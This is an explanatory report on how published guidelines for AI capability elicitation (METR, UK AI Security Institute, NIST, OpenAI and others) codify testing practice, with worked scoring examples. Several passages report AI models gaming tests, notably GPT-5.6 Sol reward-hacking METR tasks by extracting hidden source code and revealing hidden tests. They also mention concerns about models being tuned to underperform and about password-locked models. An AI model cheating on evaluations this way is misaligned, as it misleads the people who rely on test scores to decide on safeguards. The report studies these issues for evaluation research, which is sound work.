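# How much elicitation know-how published guidelines write down

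## What elicitation is, and what it means to write it down

Capability elicitation means drawing out what a trained AI model can do, so that a test does not understate it. A language model rarely shows everything it can do in reply to a plain question. Testers can often raise its score by rewriting the prompt, connecting the model to software tools, letting it work for longer, or training it a little further. AI developers do this before they release a model, government institutes do it when they test for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and independent evaluators do it when a developer gives them access. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can mislead the people who decide.

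Since 2024, evaluators, governments, developers and an industry body have published guidance on how to elicit well. Some of them say that much of the work depends on skill that experienced testers have but cannot easily write down. The guidance describes some practices in detail and others hardly at all. Even when it describes a practice in detail, an outside team that follows it may get less out of a model than the developer's own staff do.

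### One task, run four ways

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can recover a password from a small program that checks it. (The example is invented, but it resembles the "capture the flag" exercises in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, where a model has to find a secret string somewhere in a target computer system. The institute is the British government body that tests advanced models.)

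The tester first pastes the program into a chat window and asks for the password. The model immediately replies with a plausible but wrong string.

For the second run, the tester writes a better prompt that tells the model to list the checks the program makes, work backwards through each of them, and then answer. The model now gets the logic right but makes an arithmetic mistake, so it still scores zero if only the final answer counts.

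In the third run the model gets a command line and a Python interpreter. A model only produces text, so other software has to pass its commands to the computer, return the output, keep a record and prompt the model for the next step. This software is called the *harness*, or *scaffold*, and includes everything around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries so that it can carry out a task. Inside the harness the model writes a script, reads the error message and fixes the script. It is making progress when it reaches the limit on how much text it may produce.

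That limit is part of the *budget*, meaning the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), attempts, time or money that a model may use on a task. In the fourth run, the tester raises the token limit tenfold, or allows twenty attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds. This time the model finds the password. A tester with deeper access could have tried *fine-tuning* instead, which means training the model further on a specific set of tasks, here perhaps a few hundred solved puzzles of the same kind.

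So the record shows three failures and a pass, and unless the tester took the fine-tuning route it was the same model throughout.

Fine-tuning is the awkward member of this family. A model that has just trained on solved puzzles may have learned something new, as opposed to revealing something it already had. The published definitions do not try to police that line. The UK institute, in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, speaks of experiments that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, and "enhance" covers a lot. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. (That is a range across techniques, and nobody should expect it to hold for any given task.)

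Definitions differ on how far elicitation should go. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint government text from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, keeps the "unlocking or enhancing" wording but ties the effort to the level the evaluation needs, which may be below the upper limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses a separate term, "maximum elicitation", for testing that seeks the strongest credible performance under a defined budget. A firm choosing a model for its help desk wants to see how it performs in an ordinary, competent setup, while a government worried about a well-funded attacker wants to know what that attacker could get from the model.

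### When a low score is about the tester

*Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that draws out less capability than the relevant users or attackers could with methods available to them. Those people surely have a Python interpreter, so the first three runs above are under-elicited.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to infer. With the benchmark's official harness, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI staff looked through some of the model's attempts and found what they considered two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed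 175,000 characters. The staff ran the games again with the reasoning kept and with "compaction", which summarizes a long conversation. The score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scores 48%.

These are OpenAI's own figures for its own model, and it has an obvious interest in the higher one. The benchmark's makers chose a plain harness because it makes a model's weaknesses visible and comparisons between models fairer. But the two runs differ mainly in how much the model could remember, and ordinary users of OpenAI's products get memory by default. The 13.3% score therefore reflects the harness at least as much as it reflects GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to learn a new game.

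A model can also get a low score for more mundane reasons. Its safety training may make it refuse the task. The company that hosts it may run it in a degraded form, for instance with its internal numbers rounded to save memory, and the International Network warns that this can be hard to spot in aggregate results. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by staff of the UK institute, points out that tests of AI agents depend on a lot of other software, and a bug in any of it can make a task impossible to solve. The usual headline figure, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in several attempts, doesn't distinguish an incapable model from a broken test.

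So a genuine pass shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that one team, with one setup, did not get the model to do it.

"Genuine" is needed there, because elicitation can also flatter a model. If a tester adjusts the prompt forty times and reports the score on the very tasks that guided the adjustments, the setup has come to fit those tasks and will do worse on new ones. The remedy is old and comes from machine learning. Testers improve the elicitation on a *development set* of tasks and keep a separate *test set* for the reported score. Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, put the idea in plain terms in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). A benchmark, she said, is usually just a data set, whereas METR was thinking of something more like a protocol: clear the "spurious failures" out of the development runs,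 then run the test set and watch for signs of trouble. (A spurious failure, in METR's usage, has an easy and general fix and says nothing about the model's underlying ability.)

### Who has published what

The main texts, in order of date:

- March 2024: METR's *Resources* gathers its elicitation guidelines, and METR (2024) is the companion protocol; both are for developers and evaluators, have the status of an early draft (version 0.1), and bind nobody.
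- 2025: the UK AI Security Institute standardised its own teams' experiments with a protocol and offered the checklist to anyone who does evaluation work, with no legal force.
- April and August 2025: an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded issued the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) and then the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describe emerging practice for the field and create no obligations.
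- July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses developers of general-purpose models, who sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law.
- January 2026: the US standards agency released a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems.
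- May 2026: OpenAI published its playbook as advice to outside evaluators; it has no legal force, though OpenAI also decides what access to its models those evaluators get.
- July 2026: the International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, published recommendations for third-party evaluators.

Developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. By April 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published one. A framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can rewrite it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a short brief on early best practices for safety evaluations from July 2024, so the industry body published on the subject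 within months of METR.

Some of these texts draw on others. The International Network builds openly on NIST AI 800-2, refers readers to the UK institute for the details of elicitation, and cites METR's protocol for tests of agents. When three of the documents recommend the same thing, two may simply be citing the judgment of the team behind the third.

### How much an instruction fixes

To compare the documents practice by practice, this report uses its own scale, described below, for how fully an instruction determines what a team does. The scale is based on whether two competent teams would do the same thing if they had the same text and the same access to the same model but could not talk to each other.

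- *Procedure*: the text gives steps that both teams would carry out in much the same way.
- *Setting*: the text gives a value or a range, such as the International Network's starting point of keeping 20–30% of the items for the final score.
- *Named practice*: the text tells evaluators to do something without telling them how. The same network suggests letting a language model optimise the prompts, and leaves it there.
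- *Standard*: the text states the result to reach and leaves the means to the evaluator, as when OpenAI calls for the strongest credible setup.
- *Reporting duty*: the text says what to disclose about the elicitation, for example which provider served the model, as opposed to how to carry it out.
- *Silence*: the text has nothing on the matter.

The order is not a ranking of quality. A fixed token limit easily passes the two-teams test but may be obsolete within the year, while a well-chosen standard can stay useful through several generations of models. Leaving a topic out is not always a fault. The International Network, for example, deliberately leaves the design of agent harnesses out of scope and refers readers to other sources.

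Some instructions are hard to place on the scale. "Use the best available tools" is a standard, though it sounds concrete, because "best available" describes a result. One team could supply a command line and Python, another could add web search, a disassembler and a second model to check the first model's work, and each could defend its choice. "Use tools" would be a named practice. A list of the tools, with versions and permissions, would be a procedure, but it would go out of date.

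"Document each iteration" is harder to classify because it is so specific. The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed, why they changed it and how the change affected the results. Two teams could follow this exactly and keep logs in the same format while running completely different experiments, so the instruction is a reporting duty, however exact its wording. A later reader can judge from the log whether the team tried hard, and having to write down a reason for every change probably discourages lazy ones. But the instruction doesn't help a novice decide what to try next.

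A reporting duty also works only if developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described tests of chemical and biological knowledge with what STREAM, a published reporting standard, asks for. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, but all three were weak on some items, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed an elicitation guideline.

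Some instructions are clear for obvious cases but vague for others. The UK institute's checklist covers "detecting and fixing egregious failures". Any two teams would agree that a crashed tool is egregious, but they might disagree about a model that gives up after ten minutes on a task that needs an hour. The checklist item is a named practice, which METR tries to turn into a procedure with its categories of failure.

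The word "competent" is a weakness in the two-teams test, because the more experience we assume the teams have, the looser the wording can be and still lead them to act alike. METR hopes that a small team can do the elicitation its guidelines describe within a month, once the team is set up and experienced at such evaluations. That condition assumes some of the know-how at issue. The grades in the following sections assume people who can build and run an evaluation but have not worked with the particular model before.

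### Codified, correct, sufficient, feasible

Saying that a text codifies a practice means only that the text specifies what the evaluator does.

A codified practice can still be wrong. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness is about as codified as a test setup can be, since anyone could run it and treat the model the same way, but OpenAI says it hid most of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR warns of the same risk in its own guidelines. Evaluators who follow them may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if some fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

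A team can also carry out every step and still stop well below what a determined attacker would reach. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, lists five methods it uses: prompt engineering, tuning of sampling settings, fine-tuning, breaking safeguards and scaffolding. It says it still has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to the ceiling of a model's capabilities.

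The difference affects outsiders most in what they can feasibly do. A team that can only send prompts to the finished product can't follow the instruction "Fine-tune the model on similar tasks." The institute says outside evaluators need a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, access to fine-tuning, and regular technical talks with the developer's staff. The need for these talks suggests that the documents leave out some of what evaluators need to know.

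Some know-how is written down but not published. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a guide for third-party assessors on setting up the harness of its coding product Codex, along with a version of the model that METR calls "railfree". METR (2026) lists both, and discloses that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI's public playbook mentions that the company shares such specific guidance with evaluators, but does not reproduce it. A low grade for a published text therefore does not prove that nobody has written the practice down.

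### Craft, and what writing can do about it

The UK AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It says that methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so lessons do not accumulate. It expects a shared checklist only to make experiments reproducible and comparable, by having researchers start from a proper baseline, run a pilot, keep development and test data separate, and report in a common format. Researchers should also report negative results, so that colleagues do not repeat dead ends. The institute does not promise rules for the more intuitive or creative parts of the work, which it treats as "evolving norms" maintained by a working group. On this view, a written checklist covers how experiments are set up and reported, and researchers learn the rest from each other.

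In *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, criticises evaluation under the practices of the day as "much more an art than a science". Part of its evidence is how much trivial changes can affect scores. It cites Sclar and colleagues (2023), who found that subtle differences in prompt formatting moved the scores of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported shifts of about five points from changes as slight as relabelling the answer options.

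The rest of the evidence is about how quickly new methods changed benchmark records. Google's Gemini Ultra took first place on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a new way of sampling and combining answers. When both models instead used a majority vote over 32 answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting technique and narrowly took the record. Apollo argues that if the best known method changes within a week, nobody can say whether a negative result reflects the model or only the method available at the time.

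Apollo's remedy is for the field to mature as aviation did. In a nascent field, people explore and agree on few practices. In a maturing one, the parties informally agree on norms, but these are not yet firm enough to support comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo hopes for statements such as "the bad outcome is less likely than one in 10,000 under normal use", and suggests reporting how much computation it took to elicit a behaviour for the first time. Doing so would make elicitation effort a measured quantity, which goes far beyond a working group with evolving norms.

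The two views differ on whether the craft is a temporary stage or whether some of it will always remain. Apollo's examples are from 2023 and early 2024 and use models that are long out of date, so the 76 points should not be taken to describe current systems. But the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that scores are still sensitive to details of elicitation, though the details have changed. In 2026, two harness settings that most leaderboard readers would never have heard of nearly tripled a score. New kinds of model keep creating opportunities for new mistakes, which a standard written for last year's mistakes does not cover. This supports the institute's lower expectations, at least while models change this fast.

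The field has since moved perhaps one step on Apollo's scale, to the middle stage of informal agreement, which Apollo thought too early for comprehensive law. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge", and in July the International Network described its suggested proportions for dividing up test items as a rule of thumb. Even so, the EU's Code of Practice already requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

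## METR's procedure for sorting failures

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 are meant to save evaluators work. Strictly, an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do once other people have improved it has to make the improvements first, which might take months. METR proposes that the evaluator instead do some basic elicitation, look at how the model still fails, and judge whether a little more work would have fixed each failure. If so, the evaluator may score the model as if that failure were fixed, without building the fix. The resulting score is an estimate of what somebody could plausibly get out of the model with moderate effort, and it will usually be higher than what the model achieved in the test.

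METR has three reasons for wanting the higher figure. Somebody might steal the model, or its developer might release it openly, and then anyone could train it further. Even if nobody can do that, a popular product meets a great many users who try a great many prompts. And a developer could have tuned the model to fail the very tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if the tester is actively working to bring the ability back. In the companion protocol METR adds that a developer who wanted a low score hardly needed to cheat. Models at the time left training as chat assistants and did badly on long autonomous tasks until someone put in the work. (This premise has aged, since developers now sell agents for exactly such tasks.)

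On the two-teams test, the steps come out like this:

| Step | What METR specifies | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Three aims: instruction following, tool use, general agency | Named practice |
| Harness | Three minimum functions, then the "best available" | Named practice, then standard |
| Choice among versions | Run several and keep the best, or justify a shortlist | Procedure |
| Token budget | At least twice the cost of human labour | Setting |
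| Work on the development set | A loop that may end after the top five causes | Setting for the end, standard for the effort |
| Sorting failures | Definitions, long lists of examples, some tests | Procedure for clear cases, standard for the rest |
| Treating test failures | Which to correct and which to leave | Procedure, with options |
| Transcript review | What a reviewer reads and confirms | Procedure |
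| Red flags | Suspicious patterns, without thresholds | Named practice |
| Reference model | Run the whole process on a familiar model | Named practice |
| Declaration | No known easy way to improve the score much | Reporting duty that rests on a standard |

### Before the sorting starts

METR asks for "at least basic" fine-tuning, but doesn't say how much training data to use or what kind. Much of the later guidance drops fine-tuning. The harness has to let the model reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR supplied some simple agents and expected AI companies to have much better ones. The model should also be no worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using tools in the right format. If it is worse, the team has more elicitation to do.

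Most of the numbers are in the protocol, where METR sets the token budget at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person for the task. METR did not go much higher because agents at the time made poor use of extra computation. The protocol also has a rule for the number of runs, which two teams could follow in much the same way. A team that wants to show that its model falls below a danger threshold runs all the tasks, calculates a 95% confidence interval, and runs them again if the interval includes the threshold. It repeats this until the interval lies below the threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or else treats the model as above the threshold.

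The team then repeatedly finds the most important causes of failure on the development set, addresses them, and reruns the tasks. METR lets the team stop once it has fixed or patched every spurious failure and has either addressed all major types of failure or addressed the top five causes and found new types appearing in their place.

Two teams could both follow the rule about five causes and stop in very different places, depending on how finely they divide the causes. When METR classified the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o later in 2024, it used seventeen types. The top five made up about 74% of the mistakes, and the largest, "bad reasoning", made up 28%. One team might work on bad reasoning as a single cause for a year, while another might split it into five narrower causes, address those, and stop without addressing anything else.

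"Addressed" is loosely defined as well. METR accepts a real failure that the team tried and failed to fix, and the guidelines describe the required attempt only as a "good-faith best effort". A team with one idea for a fix and a team with thirty could both honestly claim to have made that effort.

### Telling a spurious failure from a real one

METR treats a failure as spurious if it has an easy fix that METR expects to work on practically every kind of task. This can be a bug fix, a small change to the harness or a little training data. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it's unclear whether more effort would help. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, though the same checking would help it succeed on another.

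Bugs always count as spurious, whether they are in the agent, the task or the infrastructure. For failures that come from a model's habits, METR offers three tests:

- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot the failure and correct it.
- GPT-4 could learn, with training, to identify examples accurately.
- The failure turns up repeatedly and mostly in the same direction.

Refusals easily pass all three, and so does what METR calls "laziness", where the model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it.

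The test of whether a model's errors run in one direction is probably the most useful, since it separates cases that look alike. If a model consistently underestimates how hard tasks are, a line in the prompt may correct the bias. If it misjudges how many tokens its plans will take, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it lacks a skill, and METR lists this as a real failure. A failure from missing knowledge is spurious if the same text could supply that knowledge for every task (today's date, say, or how the tools work), and real if each task needs its own hint.

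METR later tried something close to the GPT-4 test in its GPT-4o evaluation. It gave GPT-4-Turbo the record of a run and asked whether the agent's last action followed from its earlier reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo caught a mistake in all 20 cases, but all 20 seem to have contained genuine mistakes, so the trial doesn't show how often it would have wrongly flagged sound reasoning.

The lists overlap at the margins. METR counts giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. It also counts sticking to a few tools when others would fit better as spurious, but choosing tools badly in general as a tradeoff. A model that quits after ten minutes on a task that needs an hour could go on either list, depending on whether the rater thinks it gave up on the task or only on one approach. METR does settle some awkward cases. For example, it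 treats a browsing tool's failure to display one particular website as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because a patch for a single site is the kind of fix that overfits.

### One set of runs, several scores

Once the test runs are in, the evaluator has to deal with every spurious failure, and METR allows three ways of doing so: fix the cause and run the task again, patch the failure and let the run continue from there, or simply count the run as a success. Real failures stand. With tradeoffs a team can choose. It can patch them at test time like spurious failures, or it can take a "reasonable approach" to fixing them on the development set and then let the remaining ones stand. (On real failures METR contradicts itself. The summary tells evaluators not to correct them at test time, but the step-by-step version lets a team decide during development to patch these over too.)

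In an invented example, a model fails 30 of 50 test runs, and a rater classifies 12 of the failures as spurious, 10 as real and 8 as tradeoffs.

| How the team counts | Successes out of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 20 | 40% |
| Spurious failures count as successes | 32 | 64% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs both count | 40 | 80% |
| As in the 64% case, but a second rater calls 5 of the 12 spurious failures real | 27 | 54% |

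The guidelines allow both 64% and 80%. A team is supposed to decide about tradeoffs while it is still working on the development set, so that it can't pick the convenient answer after seeing the result. But METR does not ask the team to submit its decision to anyone.

The drop from 64% to 54% comes from five judgment calls, and because the lists overlap, five out of twelve doesn't seem far-fetched. METR provides for an outside reviewer but doesn't ask for a measure of how often raters agree. A reader who sees only "64%" can't tell how much the figure would change if someone else sorted the failures.

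A team's choice of remedy can change the score even after it has settled on its categories. In the GPT-4o work, METR took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to the mistake, sampled new actions until one was free of it, and let the agent continue, repeating this whenever the same mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three got stuck repeating the same action until the tokens ran out. At that success rate, patching the 12 spurious failures in the example would rescue about five of them and give a score of about 50%. Counting all 12 as successes gives 64%. Ten runs with a single type of mistake are weak evidence for any particular rate, but they show that the permitted remedies aren't interchangeable. Counting every spurious failure as a success takes the least work and gives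 the highest score, which is at least the cautious direction for a test of dangerous abilities.

The protocol makes these differences larger. METR divides tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person with the relevant expertise, from level 0 (one to four minutes) to level 6 (64 to 256 hours), each level covering times four times as long as the one before. The success rates at the seven levels add up to a total, *L*, and the model's "horizon" in hours is

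*H* = 4^*L* / 60

One of METR's sample profiles has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their sum, *L*, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a more generous sorting of failures raised the success rate by 0.25 at each of two levels, *L* would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. The only threshold METR was willing to set in 2024 was one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after further scaling by a factor of four. A disagreement between raters could have determined whether a model near the threshold fell above or below it.

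### What a reviewer can check

METR wanted outsiders to be able to audit all this. A reviewer reads the transcripts of the test runs and confirms that every run counted as failed comes with a summary of what went wrong and why. The reviewer also confirms that each remaining failure has an acceptable excuse, and METR lists four. The failure never appeared on the development set; or the team tried to fix it there and couldn't; or a fix for a tradeoff worked there but did not carry over; or the failure was still around after the team had dealt with the five biggest causes. (Read literally, the text lets any real failure or tradeoff through without an excuse, which METR can hardly have meant.)

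Two reviewers would apply METR's procedure in much the same way. But all four excuses concern the development set, while the transcripts METR tells the reviewer to read come from the test set. Without a log of the development work, the reviewer has to rely on the team's own account of how hard it tried.

METR's red flags help a little. Success rates should fall in a smooth S-shaped curve from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest that lucky guesses are possible. Large swings in score on a single task are also suspicious, such as METR's example of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. If the development score is well above the test score, the team may have fitted its setup to the development tasks, and METR suggests trying a less closely fitted agent to see if it does better. METR doesn't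 specify how large this gap must be, and it gives no figures for most of the other flags.

Researchers have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but METR says they should not use it to lower the total score. If the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Evaluators also can't exclude a task as memorised just because the score is surprisingly high. They need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation of a known solution. These rules make sense if the party running the test would prefer a low score, as a developer facing costly safeguards might.

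METR also wants the team to test the whole process on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check whether the score is in line with "reasonable expectations". In a footnote, it promises to replace that phrase with a specific number after a full trial. It suggests, but doesn't require, a harder check using a model that shows its abilities only when given a password.

At the end, the team signs two declarations, that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin it has added is large enough. METR offers rough estimates of how much further post-training work adds. A footnote limits the first declaration to known approaches that would predictably produce a large gain. The team doesn't have to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find such a gain within a week. In the protocol, METR words the same test as whether another team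 could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks.

This standard is sensible, but the fewer elicitation techniques a team knows, the more readily it can truthfully declare that it knows of no easy improvement. METR suggests, only as ideals, checking the declarations afterwards by letting another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected abilities with what agents later achieve.

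### The guidelines in use

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method, and that it had no experimental confirmation that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or behave as expected. It calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR hopes an experienced team will need a month, and in the protocol it also budgets a few million dollars.

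METR planned to publish improved versions after version 0.1, but does not seem to have done so. In August 2026, the text of the elicitation guidelines was unchanged from March 2024, and the footnote about the reference model still contained METR's promise to provide a number.

The GPT-4o evaluation was a partial trial of the procedure. METR ran a simple agent, with little more than a command line and Python, ten times on each of 77 tasks. Trained annotators then picked out the most consequential mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and 6 as tradeoffs (4%). The sorting would have changed how about half the failures counted, but METR left the headline score alone and presented the classification and the ten patched runs as a separate estimate of how much more elicitation might add. It also said that its elicitation had been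 limited, though it knew of no simple intervention that would help substantially. It defined "simple" as something a person could implement within a few hours, which is much more definite than "easy" in the guidelines.

Later in 2024 METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering. METR found that they did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It cited their strong reasoning and planning, large gains from a small amount of work on the harness, and a high rate of potentially fixable failures even after that work. METR apparently had about ten days to test them. The guidelines require a team to deal with every spurious failure before it moves on, so METR wasn't ready to stop by that standard. After the release, other people's harnesses improved o1-preview's coding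 substantially.

When METR tested o1 itself, it again saw a substantial jump after a few days of adjustments. It was also working with an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the release. A METR evaluator cautioned at the time against reading too much into the share of spurious failures, because METR's criteria for the label were broad. Based on earlier models, he guessed that a little effort would fix about half of these failures. His guess is close to the four in ten from the patching experiment. It would lower the 64% in the worked example to 52%.

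Access periods have not obviously become longer since then. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it had ten business days to prompt the model and used five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary. In 2024, it had estimated that experienced people would need a month.

### When the doubtful runs are the successes

METR's best-known figures today are its time horizons, which it now calculates differently. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind each estimate. Staff first get to know the model's behaviour, then use a small development set to choose a harness. This is usually an existing one: ReAct (a basic loop of reasoning and action),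 Triframe (another general-purpose agent design), or a commercial coding product such as Claude Code or Codex. They make "any tweaks needed to address spurious failures", then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's procedure still has a development set, a test set and a search for spurious failures, as it did in 2024. But METR's description includes no fine-tuning, no top-five rule, and no step at which anyone counts a fixable failure as a success. It also leaves the tweaks open-ended. However, ready-made harnesses make the choice of harness easier to repeat, and a developer's own coding product is probably closer to the developer's best setup than METR's simple agents of 2024 were.

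At the test stage, METR now reserves its careful sorting for successes. It searches the runs for "reward hacks", where a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people add others by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. METR has also tried to remove opportunities for reward hacking. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it changed or dropped tasks that were easy to reward-hack or had confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

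In 2024 METR's guidance on spurious successes was short and strict. It recommended altering and repeating a task only if there was a clear bug or if a new human trial showed that the task had become much easier. METR worried that developers would explain away high scores. Its standard rule in 2026 is to mark a run with cheating as a failure, which lowers the score. METR has a better reason for this than a developer would, but it is the same kind of judgment as before, and much more now depends on it.

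GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026, is a mild example. Smith puts the model's horizon at about 5.7 hours if reward hacks count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. The site labels Smith's news item as AI-generated, so the exact numbers need some caution.

The range became unmanageable in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

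| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that few tasks are long enough to estimate the upper end of the curve precisely. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks.

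METR suspects that the prompts in the harness and the exact task wording also affect how often a model cheats. If so, some of Sol's cheating closely resembles a spurious failure in the 2024 sense, a habit that a general change of wording might fix. The old remedy would be to change the wording and run the tasks again, but METR reports no such rerun in its summary. It instead judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

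METR has since changed the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. It's hard to see how a rater would sort those failures with the 2024 tests. An attentive person without expertise can spot a refusal or a crashed tool, but probably can't tell why an evaluation design is useless.

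## Elicitation as a controlled experiment: the safety institutes' protocols

METR devotes most of its 2024 guidelines to what a team should do with a failed run, whereas the government institutes treat elicitation as an experiment. A team changes how it runs the model, compares the result with the previous one, and reports a score from tasks it did not use to choose the setup. Most of this is ordinary statistics that applies equally to experiments in other fields, so it offers little help in deciding what to change.

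### The UK checklist

The UK AI Security Institute spent two months standardising how its own teams run elicitation experiments. It announced the resulting checklist on 16 July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. The announcement groups the checklist under scientific rigour, internal knowledge sharing and "elicitation craftsmanship".

The announcement's guidance on rigour is to establish an appropriate baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. A baseline is the score before the improvement, and a weak one makes almost anything look good. One technique on the institute's list has several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Comparing that with a single copy answering once may show only that more tokens help, so a fairer baseline would be a single copy with the same total number of tokens. The announcement does not explain what makes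 a baseline appropriate.

The choice of analysis can change the conclusion a team draws from the same data. In an invented example, a model solves 50 of 100 items with an old prompt and 60 with a new one. If the team treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 10 could easily be luck. But both prompts ran on the same items. Suppose they gave the same result on 80 items, and of the other 20, the model solved 15 only with the new prompt and 5 only with the old one. A paired analysis uses just those 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. A team that chooses its analysis after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion it prefers. A pilot study shows roughly how often the two prompts give different results, which the team can use to estimate how many items it needs.

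The institute also wants researchers to properly handle "train-test distribution shift" (the tuning tasks may differ in kind from the final ones) and to avoid data leakage, where information about the final tasks gets into the tuning.

The checklist includes advice on designing prompts and building scaffolds. Researchers should fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses external tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Nobody can literally try every way of writing a prompt, so this last item is a standard to aim for. The announcement only names the baseline, the pilot and the separation of data, though anyone trained in running experiments would carry them out in fairly similar ways. The checklist is a separate document and may be more specific.

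The announcement does not list the "evolving norms" for the creative side of the work. Researchers learn these from a community of practice inside the institute, which outsiders can't join even if they have the checklist. The institute does say it wants the field to have common tools and places to exchange results.

According to the announcement, the institute uses elicitation to imitate particular kinds of attacker, who differ in their skill with the techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing budget. This could narrow the search for good prompts, since a team imitating a chemistry student with a laptop can rule out many setups. But someone first has to describe the student in enough detail, which also takes judgment.

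### Three sets of tasks

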